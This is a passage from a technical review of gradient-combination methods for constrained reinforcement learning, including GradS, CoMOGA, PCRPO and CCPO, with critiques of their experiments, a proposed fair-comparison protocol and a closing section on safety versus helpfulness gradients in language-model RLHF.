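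The selection step also doesn't check whether a constraint's multiplier is zero. Suppose the car stays in its lane well enough for the lane multiplier to be zero, but collides too often. If the lane constraint comes first after the shuffle, GradS drops the collision constraint as redundant and then multiplies the lane gradient by zero, so the update does nothing for safety. An implementer can avoid this by removing constraints with a zero multiplier before step 1.

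### The bound for GradS

GradS comes with a bound on the average squared length of the constraint gradient that it uses, written here as $v_c$. If every cost gradient has length at most $M$ and curvature at most $L$, then after $T$ updates with learning rate $\alpha$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert v_c\rVert^2\le\frac{J_c(\theta_0)-J_c^*}{\alpha T}+M^2\left(\mathbb{E}[N_R]+\mathbb{E}[N_C]\right)+\frac{\alpha M^2L}2.$$

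Here $J_c(\theta_0)$ is the initial cost, $J_c^*$ is the lowest possible cost, and $N_R$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of redundant and conflicting constraints that GradS drops at an update.

The first term shrinks as training continues, and a smaller learning rate reduces the last one, but neither affects the middle term. If GradS drops one constraint in 30% of updates, the bound therefore never falls below $0.3M^2$.

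The bound is uninformative once GradS drops an average of at least one constraint per update. Ignoring the multipliers, $v_c$ is a single cost gradient scaled by at most 1, so its squared length never exceeds $M^2$. In the driving example, GradS drops two constraints per update, so the theorem's bound on this squared length is above $2M^2$.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the extra terms help training escape poor local optima by letting it settle near a stationary point instead of exactly on it, but an upper bound can't establish that. The theorem also leaves out the reward gradient and the cost limits, and a policy with a small cost gradient may still be far over its limits.

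### Experiments with two and three costs

Yao and colleagues tested GradS on three robots that follow a circular path (a ball, a car and a drone) and two that drive to a goal (a point robot and a car). The two-cost version of each task limits high speed and either boundary crossings or collisions. The three-cost version adds a penalty for moving too slowly. The first two costs are likely to be redundant with each other, while the two speed costs are likely to conflict.

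The experiments combined GradS with Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG, but used only PPO on the goal tasks. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with 20 episodes per seed. For every method, the reported normalised cost is the largest ratio of any cost to its limit, so a value above 1 means that at least one limit was broken.

The three baselines differ only in how they weight the constraints. One sums them all, one penalises whichever constraint exceeds its limit by the most, and one picks a constraint at random. The paper labels the last one CRPO, but it is a Lagrangian adaptation that adds the sampled cost gradient to the reward gradient at every update instead of switching between the two.

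The next table gives reward and normalised cost on the circle tasks, averaged over the four base algorithms. These averages are calculated from the individual results because several of the paper's printed averages do not match its rows. The largest error is for the CRPO variant on the ball with three costs, where the paper prints an average reward of 504 instead of 696.

| Task | GradS | All constraints | CRPO variant | Most violated |
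|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two costs | 250 / 1.10 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 |
| Car, two costs | 217 / 1.11 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 |
| Drone, two costs | 367 / 0.92 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 |
| Ball, three costs | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
| Car, three costs | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 |
| Drone, three costs | 551 / 1.01 | 312 / 1.75 | 633 / 3.06 | 314 / 1.70 |

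GradS performed best overall. On the drone task with two costs, it earned a reward of 367 while staying within the limits. The methods that penalise all constraints, or only the worst one, also stayed within the limits but earned about a third less. The CRPO variant earned more reward than GradS on every circle task, but its cost was well over the limit. With three costs, GradS was the only method whose average cost was near or below the limit.

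The individual results are more mixed. GradS had a normalised cost of 1 or less in 15 of the 28 combinations of task and base algorithm, compared with 8 for adding up all constraints, 6 for the most-violated rule and 3 for the CRPO variant. When GradS exceeded the limit, it was usually by no more than 10%. The CRPO variant had slightly higher reward and slightly lower cost than GradS in three combinations. One was the car driving to a goal with two costs, where the CRPO variant had a reward of 31.4 at a cost of 1.03, compared with 30.6 at 1.11 for GradS. Those differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. When the same car also had to keep a minimum speed, GradS met the limits but its reward fell to 2.2.

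It is not clear why GradS is safer than the CRPO variant. When GradS drops nothing, both methods make the same kind of update: they pick one constraint at random and give it full weight. When GradS drops one of two constraints, it halves the weight. So with equal multipliers, GradS would put less weight on costs than the CRPO variant does. Its lower costs must come from larger multipliers or some other difference in training. Logs of the multipliers would help show which.

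Yao and colleagues also increased the number of constraints on the ball task, and GradS performed consistently while the other methods remained unsafe. But they made the new constraints by slightly changing existing speed thresholds and boundaries, so this tests how well GradS handles near-duplicates, which it was designed to handle. None of the baselines projects gradients, so the experiments don't show whether dropping a constraint is better than projecting its gradient.

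### CoMOGA and the local problem

In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024) put all the limits into one small optimisation problem. Their method, CoMOGA, is meant for tasks with several rewards and several costs, such as controlling a robot that should be both fast and energy-efficient.

For a single reward with gradient $g_r$, the largest first-order gain from a step of length $\epsilon$ is $e=\epsilon\lVert g_r\rVert$. (CoMOGA can also measure length with the Fisher matrix, as a trust-region method does.) Instead of looking for the most rewarding step of that length, one can look for the shortest step that gains $e$, and the answer is the same. This turns an objective into a constraint. With several rewards, CoMOGA solves

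$$\min_\Delta\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_{r,j}\cdot\Delta\ge\omega_je_j\ \text{ for every reward }j,\qquad J_i-g_i\cdot\Delta\le d_i\ \text{ for every cost }i.$$

The user's preference $\omega_j$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its best possible gain reward $j$ should get. If the solution is longer than $\epsilon$, CoMOGA shortens it. If any cost is already over its limit, CoMOGA removes the reward conditions and finds the shortest step that brings every predicted cost back within its limit.

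The running example shows how this differs from PCGrad. Take one reward with $\omega=1$, the speed cost with a limit of 25, and $\epsilon=0.1$:

| Speed cost | Step | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.100, 0) | +0.200 | +0.100 |
| 24.95 | (0.089, 0.045) | +0.179 | +0.045 |
| 25 | (0.071, 0.071) | +0.141 | 0 |
| 40 | (−0.071, 0.071) | −0.141 | −0.141 |

When the speed cost is 10, CoMOGA takes the full reward step. At the limit of 25, it follows the reward gradient projected off the speed gradient, which is the best first-order step there. With one reward, CoMOGA therefore behaves much like CPO. Adding motor strain as a second cost doesn't change the step as long as the strain is at least 0.2 below its limit, whereas under PCGrad it could interfere with the step at any level. Adding an exact duplicate of the speed cost doesn't change the step either, because it repeats an existing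 constraint.

The problem sometimes has no solution. If speed and strain are both exactly at their limits, no step meets the reward condition, so CoMOGA makes no update, which is right at a Pareto-stationary point. But CoMOGA can also stop too early. For example, if the gradients are exactly opposed, with $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_1=(-1,0)$, and the cost is 24.95, the full reward step would exceed the limit but half of it would not. The condition requires the full gain, so there is no solution. Reducing the required gain until the problem becomes solvable would fix this.

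Kim and colleagues prove that a modified version converges to a policy that no other safe policy beats on every reward, provided that the states and actions are finite and the step sizes shrink suitably. Their theorem covers a family of updates. When every limit holds, these updates multiply the weights on the costs by a factor that shrinks to zero, and when a limit is broken, they do the same to the weights on the rewards. In the long run, they therefore switch between rewards and costs, much as CRPO does. The theorem supports the claim that blending does no harm in the long run, but doesn't show that it helps.

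In the experiments, CoMOGA trained one policy that takes the preferences as an input. The main measure was hypervolume, the volume of reward combinations that at least one setting of the policy can match or beat. On two-legged and four-legged robots with two rewards (following speed commands and saving energy) and three costs (for balance, body height and the timing of footsteps), CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume and met every limit. It did the same on four navigation tasks with one or two costs, where two of its three competitors broke a limit on at least one task.

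An ablation on the legged robots, in which Kim and colleagues combined CAGrad with Lagrange multipliers, is more informative about gradient conflict. This version broke one of the limits on the four-legged robot. On the two-legged robot it met all of them but had a much lower hypervolume than CoMOGA. So adding a multi-task method to an ordinary safe one doesn't reproduce CoMOGA's results. But the comparison changes how both rewards and costs are handled, so it is impossible to tell which change made the difference.

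Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CoMOGA may reach only a narrow range of trade-offs because it never lets any reward fall. For example, a policy that is fast but wasteful can't become slow and efficient if every step must preserve its speed.

### Switching with several rewards and costs

*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) keeps CRPO's switching rule and applies conflict-averse blending only to the rewards. When every cost is within its limit plus a tolerance, its algorithm, CR-MOPO, updates the policy with a version of CAGrad adapted to trust regions. If several costs are over their limits, the algorithm reduces any one of them.

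When policies are stored as tables and one is drawn at random from those that met the limits during training, its shortfall from a Pareto-optimal safe policy and its violation of each limit both provably shrink as $1/\sqrt T$. The method averages the weights over time, as Zhou and colleagues proposed, to reduce the bias from noisy weights.

The theorem holds whichever violated limit is chosen at each step, but progress can be slow in practice. Suppose that two costs are over their limits and their gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.9. A step of length 0.1 down the first gradient lowers the first cost by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.09. An equal step down the second gradient does the reverse, so each cost falls by only 0.01 over the two steps. Two steps of the same length down the direction halfway between the gradients would lower each cost by 0.045. Alternating between the costs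 causes the same kind of oscillation that CRPO was originally criticized for, but between two costs instead of between reward and cost.

Noise causes more problems for switching as the number of costs grows. If three costs sit exactly at their limits and their estimation errors are independent and symmetric, at least one estimate will exceed its limit in seven out of eight updates on average, so with no tolerance the algorithm would work on the rewards in only one update out of eight. CoMOGA's recovery step has the same weakness.

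On a simulated walker with a cost limit of 1.5, CR-MOPO scored above 600 for moving and above 800 for height, while LP3, an earlier method that learns a weight for each constraint, scored about 250 and 800. On a humanoid, CR-MOPO scored about 600 and at least 400 for movement in two directions, while LP3 scored 400 and 300. CR-MOPO also had higher reward and better safety than two single-reward methods, PCPO and P3O, on two of the usual speed-limit tasks. In most of the runs on their own benchmark, Gu and colleagues started enforcing the limits only after 40 epochs, so those results don't measure safety throughout training.

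A variant called CR-MOPO-S is closer to blending reward and cost than CR-MOPO is. It treats the cost as an extra objective while the policy is within its limits, so the policy keeps some distance from them. When Gu and colleagues tested it on a running task with a strict limit of 0.005 per step, it did better than both CR-MOPO and CRPO on reward and cost. This result comes from one task, and CR-MOPO might have kept the same margin if given a stricter limit.

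### Choosing between dropping, projecting and a joint problem

An implementer should first find out which constraints matter at the current policy by logging each cost relative to its limit and the cosine between every pair of gradients. A cost far below its limit can be left out of the update, whatever its gradient. This often leaves only one or two active constraints, for which the simpler methods are enough.

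Dropping constraints works well when they are near-duplicates. Keeping the one that exceeds its limit by the largest proportion is better than keeping one at random, because a small step that reduces it will usually reduce the other too. Using proportions also prevents a cost recorded in large units from always being the one kept. Conflicting constraints should stay in the calculation, since ignoring one makes it worse. GradS saves no backward passes, because it needs every gradient to decide which to drop. Picking a constraint at random before differentiating is faster, though the results of the CRPO variant suggest watching the costs closely.

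Pairwise projection is suitable when only the reward and one cost are active. With three or more gradients, a joint projection such as UPGrad takes little more computation and never opposes any of the estimated gradients. It makes the most sense when lower cost is always better, for example when all the limits are zero.

When the limits are positive and two or more are active, the most natural choice is to solve a joint optimization problem like CoMOGA's, because it accounts for the room left under each limit as well as the angles between gradients. This method needs reliable cost estimates in the same units as the limits, and a small tolerance so that noise doesn't trigger constant recovery steps. It also needs a rule for cases with no solution. If two limits can't both be met, no way of combining gradients will fix that, and the developer has to decide which limit takes priority.

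## Testing whether projection improves on switching

CRPO has been criticized for wasting data near the limit and briefly exceeding it. Projection and blending are meant to fix this, so the natural test is to compare them with switching while keeping everything else equal. Nobody appears to have published that test. Existing comparisons change several things at once, and none includes a version that blends the two gradients in the same slack zone without projecting them.

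### PCRPO against CRPO

Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with CRPO on two tasks from their own benchmark, Safety-MuJoCo. In one, a walking robot earns reward for forward speed and has a cost for joint effort, with a limit of 40. In the other, a humanoid earns reward for standing up and has a cost for effort and for forces on its body, with a limit of 1,200. PCRPO had higher reward and lower cost than CRPO on both tasks. The paper presents these results as training curves without a table of final values, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

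To encourage exploration, Gu and colleagues ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps. The curves therefore partly show how fast each method reduces the cost of a policy trained without a safety limit. The slack on either side of the limit was 5 for the walker and 300 for the humanoid, so when the cost is above 45 for the walker or 1,500 for the humanoid, PCRPO takes steps that use only the cost gradient, as CRPO does. Projection therefore plays no part in the early recovery.

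The lower cost is also weak evidence for projection. PCRPO's policy tends to drift to the lower edge of its slack zone, which is 35 for the walker and 900 for the humanoid, and CRPO would have a lower cost too if its limit were set to those values. The higher reward is more interesting, because a stricter limit would not normally produce it.

An ablation on the walker varied the slack zone, again with a limit of 40:

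| Variant | Upper slack | Lower slack | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2SR | Infinite | 0 | 0.01 for reward steps, 0.05 for blended steps |
| 3SR-G | 20, shrinking | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4S-F | 20 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 4S-G | 20, shrinking | 20, shrinking | 0.01 |

When the zone was fixed (4S-F), cost settled at the edge of the zone instead of at the limit. When the zone shrank (4S-G), cost converged to the limit and reward stayed high. Gu and colleagues report that all four variants balanced reward and cost better than CRPO. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on a particular choice of slack, but all four variants also project, so the ablation cannot separate the effect of projection from that of blending.

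The KL limits also differ. For small updates, KL divergence grows with the square of the step length, so a limit of 0.05 allows steps about 2.2 times as long as a limit of 0.01. The 2SR variant could therefore move faster than the others for reasons unrelated to its slack. The paper lists KL settings only for PCRPO's variants, so a replication should also set and report CRPO's.

A second ablation, on the humanoid, compared PCRPO with SCRPO, which projects only the cost-reducing gradient. PCRPO did better on both reward and cost. Its lower cost is unsurprising, because two-sided projection always gives cost more weight. Its implied multiplier is larger by a factor of

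$$1+\frac{|g_r\cdot g_c|}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2},$$

which is 2 in the running example. A plain blend with twice the weight on cost would have made the same correction. The higher reward is harder to explain this way, and a comparison with matched multipliers would show whether it depends on projection at all.

### PCRPO against other safe methods

Gu and colleagues also tested PCRPO on speed-limit tasks from OmniSafe, a library of safe learning algorithms, with 10 million steps per run. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to PPO, and with PCPO and CUP, which take a reward step and then project the policy back towards the limit. (That projection acts on policies, not on one gradient against another.)

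On the one-legged hopper, PCRPO earned the most reward and stayed within the cost limit of 25, which CUP and PPO-Lagrangian had difficulty meeting. On the four-legged ant, PCRPO and PCPO met the limit, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it. PCRPO earned more reward than PCPO. But the limit on the ant task was 0.5, one-fiftieth of the usual 25, so the ant results may not apply at the usual limit.

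The methods were also not tuned equally. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian first ran with settings that OmniSafe's developers had tuned, including a learning rate of 0.0003. Gu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a learning rate of 0.001 and no decay for every method, and PCRPO's lead was larger. This rate did not suit all the methods equally, because it was PCRPO's own setting and more than three times the tuned value for CUP and PPO-Lagrangian. The learning rate also matters less to PCRPO, whose policy step depends on a KL limit.

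PCRPO's slack zone differed from task to task, an adjustment that its competitors lacked. The zone ran from 0.25 to 0.75 on the ant and from 16 to 25 on the hopper. On the swimmer it covered every cost below the limit of 3.5, so PCRPO never took a pure reward step there.

### A rerun on four navigation tasks

No neutral benchmark appears to have rerun PCRPO, but Hao and colleagues included it as a competitor to their own method, CCPO. They trained four kinds of robot to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with five random seeds per method. The table gives the violation rate and the return, averaged over the last 10% of training:

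| Method | Point | Car | Doggo | Racecar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |
| PCRPO | 42.8% / 22.0 | 11.9% / 24.9 | 16.8% / 8.8 | 6.6% / 15.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5% / 19.3 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 17.6% / 3.3 |
| CPO | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 26.1% / 17.7 |

PCRPO's results vary by task. It had a much lower violation rate than PPO-Lagrangian on the car and racecar tasks, with nearly the same return on car and nearly five times the return on racecar. The two methods were closer on the point task. On the four-legged Doggo robot, PCRPO had the highest violation rate and the lowest return of the eight constrained methods that Hao and colleagues tested. Its slack zone may have been a poor fit for that task, since the original PCRPO experiments used a different zone for almost every robot, and Hao and colleagues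 don't report which one they used.

The choice of measure also favours CCPO. CCPO is designed to eliminate violations, whereas PCRPO, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are designed only to keep average cost under a limit. A policy can meet an average cost limit of 25, as intended, and still violate a constraint in many episodes.

CCPO's results are strong, but they don't isolate the effect of projection, because CCPO also replaces ordinary cost with a learned risk signal that could account for much of the improvement. FRI, an earlier method, also learns which states are safe but doesn't project reward and safety gradients against each other. On the point task, its violation rate was 4.8%, almost the same as CCPO's 4.9%, which hints that the learned signal could explain CCPO's low rate there. FRI's return was lower, though, and varied widely between seeds. On the racecar task, FRI's violation rate was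 84%, so a learned safety signal is not enough by itself.

A comparison on a simpler emergency-braking problem also left out both CRPO and PCRPO. CCPO stopped a car safely from all 15 starting states, and its average cost of control was within 1.05% of the best possible. CPO was also safe, but its average cost was 39% above the best possible. PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and the penalty-based method P3O each failed from at least one starting state.

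Even an ablation that removed CCPO's projection would need care, because when the two gradients conflict, dividing each by its norm and adding them gives the same direction as CCPO's projection. The relevant comparison for CCPO is therefore between inverse-norm weights and other weights.

### Results for KFCPO, BSPG and DRCORL

Lim and Yoo tested KFCPO with three seeds and 1 million steps on four tasks in which a point robot or a car reaches goals or presses buttons. When the point robot had to reach goals, KFCPO had a cost of 21.5 and earned 50.2% more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian, the next best method that met the cost limit. CPO earned more reward than KFCPO on this task, but its cost of 28.1 was over the limit. When the car had to reach goals, KFCPO had a cost of 16.1 and earned 10.3% more reward than CUP, the next best method within the limit.

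On the button tasks, KFCPO was the only method that consistently met the limit, though every method earned little reward. Lim and Yoo suggest that the networks were too small, with 64 units per layer for 76 or 88 inputs.

These experiments don't show which part of KFCPO helped, because Lim and Yoo did not separately test its different approximation to the Fisher matrix, its smooth weights, its one-sided projection and its rule that undoes large updates. They also did not compare KFCPO with CRPO or PCRPO. The runs were a tenth as long as those in the PCRPO comparison, which puts methods with a learned multiplier at a disadvantage. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian gained reward early but spent a long time over the limit while their multipliers adjusted.

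Fan and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons with CRPO. On one task, in which a point robot reaches goals, BSPG earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and kept its cost closer to the limit, while the costs of the other two methods settled well below it. They caution that this result doesn't establish a general ranking across environments, and they report curves but no ablation.

CRPO's low cost in this experiment is puzzling because it takes full reward steps below the limit, and simple alternation at the limit doesn't explain the result. Either the reward steps made little progress, or noisy estimates and large cost steps kept pushing CRPO back. BSPG also has a term that pulls cost up towards the limit, which could explain its higher reward even if projection contributed nothing. Removing that term from BSPG, or adding it to CRPO, would separate its effect from that of projection.

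*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies PCRPO's rule to offline learning, in which the algorithm has only a fixed set of recorded experience. Its method, DRCORL, trains a generative model to imitate the behaviour in the data, then trains a small policy to improve on that behaviour without moving too far from it. To guard against underestimating cost, DRCORL averages the predictions of several cost critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation before comparing the result with the limit.

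The table compares DRCORL with the highest-reward safe baseline on each of four speed-limit tasks. Rewards are relative to the range in the data, and a cost below 1 meets the limit.

| Task | DRCORL: reward / cost | Best safe baseline: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.89 | −1.01 / 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| Walker2D | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.07 |

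DRCORL was the only one of seven methods to meet the cost limit on all four tasks. On Walker2D, however, BCQ-Lagrangian, which uses a learned multiplier, had higher reward and lower cost. DRCORL's safety could also come from its cautious cost estimate and imitation model, since none of the six baselines used the same combination.

Guo and colleagues describe two versions of their algorithm, one that switches as CRPO does and one that projects in a slack zone, but their main results don't compare them. Offline learning would suit that comparison because both versions would learn from the same data. But an offline comparison couldn't measure violations during training, because the policy doesn't act until training is over.

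There is one complication. Both of DRCORL's gradients include the same term, $h$, which keeps the policy close to the data. If $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the gradients without it, the algorithm tests the sign of

$$(g_r+h)\cdot(g_c+h)=g_r\cdot g_c+h\cdot(g_r+g_c)+\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

In the running example, $h=(0,2)$ changes the inner product from −2 to 4. Reward and cost conflict as much as before, but the algorithm no longer projects.

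### Possible causes of the improvement

When a method such as PCRPO beats CRPO, at least five differences could be responsible. The slack zone may act as a safety margin. Using both gradients in one step may reduce the amount of data needed. Projection may choose a better weight for each gradient. The updates may be longer, or the settings may suit the task better.

The complaint about oscillation supports the second explanation more directly than the third. In the running example, a single step along $g_r+g_c$ replaced CRPO's pair of steps, and computing that step requires no projection.

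A small calculation shows what projection could add. Suppose that the gradients in the running example never change and that every update has a length of 0.1. Each method takes just enough pure reward steps or pure cost steps to hold average cost steady, much as a policy at the edge of a slack zone would. The table gives the average reward gained per update. The first and last columns repeat the calculation after a developer records the same costs in different units:

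| Method | Costs × 0.1 | Original costs | Costs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Plain average | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.065 |
| Two-sided projection | 0.139 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Blend with the best fixed weight | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

With the original costs, the plain average more than doubles the rate of switching, and projection does slightly worse than that. When the costs are badly scaled, the plain average loses nearly all its advantage, while projection keeps most of its own. A blend with the right fixed weight does best in every column. In this simple setting, projection therefore gives a reasonable weight without tuning.

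Real gradients are noisy and change during training, so these numbers will not apply to actual training runs, but the calculation suggests where to look for a benefit. PCRPO's OmniSafe experiments standardised the advantages for both reward and cost, which usually brings the two gradients closer in scale, so a plain average may have worked well there too.

This makes an unprojected blend the most important missing control. It would keep PCRPO's slack zone, step length and rules outside the zone, and replace only the projected average with $\tfrac12(g_r+g_c)$, which would require changing one line of code. Gu and colleagues rejected this option because of their mistaken argument about vector length.

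### The multi-task dispute over fixed weights

Researchers in multi-task learning had a similar argument a few years earlier. After PCGrad appeared in 2020, many papers proposed new ways to combine conflicting gradients and reported improvements over a plain sum. In 2022, two papers questioned whether those improvements were real.

Kurin and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), compared specialised methods with adding up the losses. With the usual regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task learning, the plain sum matched or beat the specialised methods. Their tests included the robot-arm tasks on which PCGrad had originally done well. They suggested that many of the specialised methods help mainly by acting as regularisers.

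In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the fixed weights instead. On translation and image tasks, the specialised methods achieved no better trade-offs than a well-tuned weighted sum. Their apparent gains could come from choosing a different trade-off, or from comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) gave the main theoretical reply in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They studied linear networks too small to fit every task perfectly, and proved that a weighted sum can fail to reach some Pareto-optimal solutions whatever the weights. The missing solutions tend to be balanced ones, which developers often want. MGDA found some of these solutions in their experiments. A weighted sum misses solutions that lie in a dent in the frontier of achievable results,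 because points on either side of the dent give a better weighted sum.

Later results have not settled the dispute. Quinton and Rey's joint projection improved little on a plain average for most of their image datasets, and Huang, Xu and colleagues trained their balancing robot by adjusting the weights alone. But Munn and colleagues' gains from one-sided projection were larger on tasks where the gradients conflicted more. That pattern is harder to attribute to better tuning, which would not obviously help more on those tasks.

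### Fixed weights under a cost limit

The critique applies only partly to safe learning. A multi-task developer can try many weights and keep the best. A safety researcher can do the same in simulation, but the right multiplier varies greatly between tasks and also changes with the cost limit. On a physical robot, each badly chosen multiplier could mean a run with many violations. A rule that finds a good weight automatically is therefore more useful here, even if it never beats the best fixed weight.

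The best weight also changes during training as the relative lengths of the gradients change. Unlike a fixed weight, projection adapts to this at each update.

The reply about unreachable solutions is weaker here than in multi-task learning. For a finite CMDP with all stationary policies available, the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a convex set, so the frontier has no non-convex regions. Such regions can appear when a neural network cannot represent every policy.

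Even with convexity, fixed weights can also fail to single out the best policy under a cost limit. Suppose that part of the frontier is a straight line between one policy with a reward of 100 and a cost of 20 and another with a reward of 300 and a cost of 120. With a multiplier of 2, both policies and every mixture of them score 60 on $J_r-2J_c$. The second policy scores higher if the multiplier is slightly below 2, and the first does if it is slightly above. No fixed multiplier therefore singles out the mixture with a cost of 25, although it is the best policy when the cost limit is 25.

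Solving this problem requires feedback from the measured cost. A learned multiplier, CRPO's switch and PCRPO's slack zone all use this feedback, but projection doesn't, because its weights depend only on the gradients. The appropriate baseline for a projection method in safe learning is therefore a well-tuned rule that adjusts the weight as cost changes. Beating a single fixed weight would show only that feedback is useful.

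### A protocol for a fair comparison

A fair test would vary one component at a time. Seven versions cover the main explanations:

| Version | Update near the limit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| CRPO | $g_r$ or $g_c$ | Baseline |
| CRPO with a lower limit | $g_r$ or $g_c$ | Effect of a safety margin |
| Plain blend | $\tfrac12(g_r+g_c)$ | Effect of using both gradients |
| Tuned blend | $g_r+\lambda g_c$ with a fixed $\lambda$ | Effect of choosing a better weight |
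| PCRPO | $\tfrac12(g_r^++g_c^+)$ | Effect of projection |
| Averaged projection weight | $g_r+\bar\lambda g_c$ | Whether the current angle matters |
| PID Lagrangian | $g_r+\lambda g_c$ with a learned $\lambda$ | Whether a slack zone is needed |

The four versions that blend in a slack zone should use the same zone and the same rules outside it. The averaged version calculates the multiplier that projection implies at each update, counting it as 1 when the gradients don't conflict, but applies the average multiplier over, say, the last 50 updates. Over time, its weights are nearly the same as PCRPO's, but they don't adjust to each new angle between the gradients. If it performs as well as PCRPO, most of PCRPO's adjustments to the angle were probably responses to noise.

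To control for step length, every version should rescale its update to the same KL divergence and log the divergence that results. Projection should use the Fisher inner product so that the rescaled step keeps its first-order guarantee. Two versions with the same multiplier and batch then make the same update, so any difference in results must come from how they choose the multiplier. A second set of runs without rescaling would show whether projection helps by taking shorter steps when the gradients are nearly opposed.

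Each version should be tuned with the same number of trial configurations, perhaps 20, on seeds not used in the final comparison. Slack widths, their decay and blend weights all count as settings to tune. Each version's chosen configuration should then run unchanged on several tasks, including one that records costs in different units. If projection's advantage is that it needs less tuning, that advantage should appear across these tasks.

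The test should include at least two tasks where the reward and cost gradients often conflict near a positive cost limit, and one where they rarely conflict. PCRPO and the plain blend are the same algorithm when the gradients never conflict, so a difference between their results on the low-conflict task shows how much results vary by chance.

Three or five seeds are too few to detect the differences that seem likely. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two methods, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 17 seeds per method. With five seeds per method, the difference has to be about two standard deviations. PCRPO's return on the racecar task had a standard deviation of 1.6, so a comparison with five seeds per method would reliably detect only differences of at least about 3.3, or 21% of PCRPO's average return.

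Safety should count from the first update, with no period in which the algorithm ignores cost. The results should include final reward and cost from fresh episodes, the number of updates in which cost exceeded the limit, and the total excess. Because some methods settle below the limit, each should run at several limits, such as 20, 25 and 30. Readers can then compare methods at equal safety by plotting reward against measured cost.

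The logs should include the cosine from the whole batch and from split batches, the norm ratio, the constraint residual and the implied multiplier. To test the complaint about oscillation, they should also record the total distance the policy moves and its final distance from its starting point over each stretch of, say, 20 updates near the limit. If CRPO wastes steps by reversing itself, the total distance will be much larger than the final distance.

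The clearest evidence for projection would be a higher reward than the tuned blend's at the same measured cost, with no more violations during training. The advantage should be larger on tasks where the split-batch cosine is often negative, and it should shrink when the averaged weight replaces the current one. If PCRPO only matches the tuned blend, but does so with one configuration across all tasks and cost scales, projection is useful as a substitute for tuning.

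If the plain blend does as well as PCRPO and both beat CRPO, the benefit comes from using both gradients in one step. If CRPO does as well as they do once its limit is lowered, the slack zone was acting as a safety margin. If the PID Lagrangian method matches all the blends with the same tuning budget, an implementer can use a single combined gradient and avoid the second backward pass.

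## Safety and helpfulness gradients in language-model training

Chatbot developers face a version of the same problem. A language model that learns to answer every request will also answer dangerous ones, but training it to refuse can make it worse at mathematics or lead it to refuse harmless questions. Researchers call this loss of ability the alignment tax. Since 2025, several papers have treated the tax as a conflict between gradients and tried to reduce it by projection or blending.

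### The constrained problem for a language model

In the terms of a CMDP, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the language model. Once the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is complete, one scoring model rates its helpfulness, $R(x,y)$, and another its harmfulness, $C(x,y)$, where a score of zero or less counts as safe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, write the usual problem as

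$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le0.$$

The KL term keeps the model close to its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, solves this problem with a learned Lagrange multiplier. In other papers, the first objective is either an ability the model already has, such as mathematics, or a customer's own training task. Here $g_r$ is the direction that improves the first objective in each case, and $g_c$ is the direction that makes answers safer.

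When a robot learns to walk, a single batch of experience supplies both gradients. In language-model training, $g_c$ often comes from harmful requests and $g_r$ from mathematics or coding problems. A model could in principle refuse the harmful requests and solve the problems, so any conflict between the gradients arises because the model processes both kinds of prompt with the same parameters. Using separate prompts makes the sampling errors in the two gradients nearly independent, but noise still pulls the measured cosine between them towards zero.

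The other difference is that the limit applies to the average cost, so a model can meet it while still giving unsafe answers. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the limit, even though the second answer is unsafe. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose average cost was −1.78, within the limit, although 31% of its answers were harmful. Training with Safe RLHF left that share almost unchanged, at 32%. Li and colleagues suspect that Safe RLHF's multiplier shrank quickly because the average was already within the limit.

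### RePO's penalty for each unsafe answer

Peng and colleagues call this problem safety compensation. Their method, RePO (rectified policy optimization), replaces $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so that a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. In the two-answer example the average cost becomes 2.5, which is over the limit. Each update has four steps:

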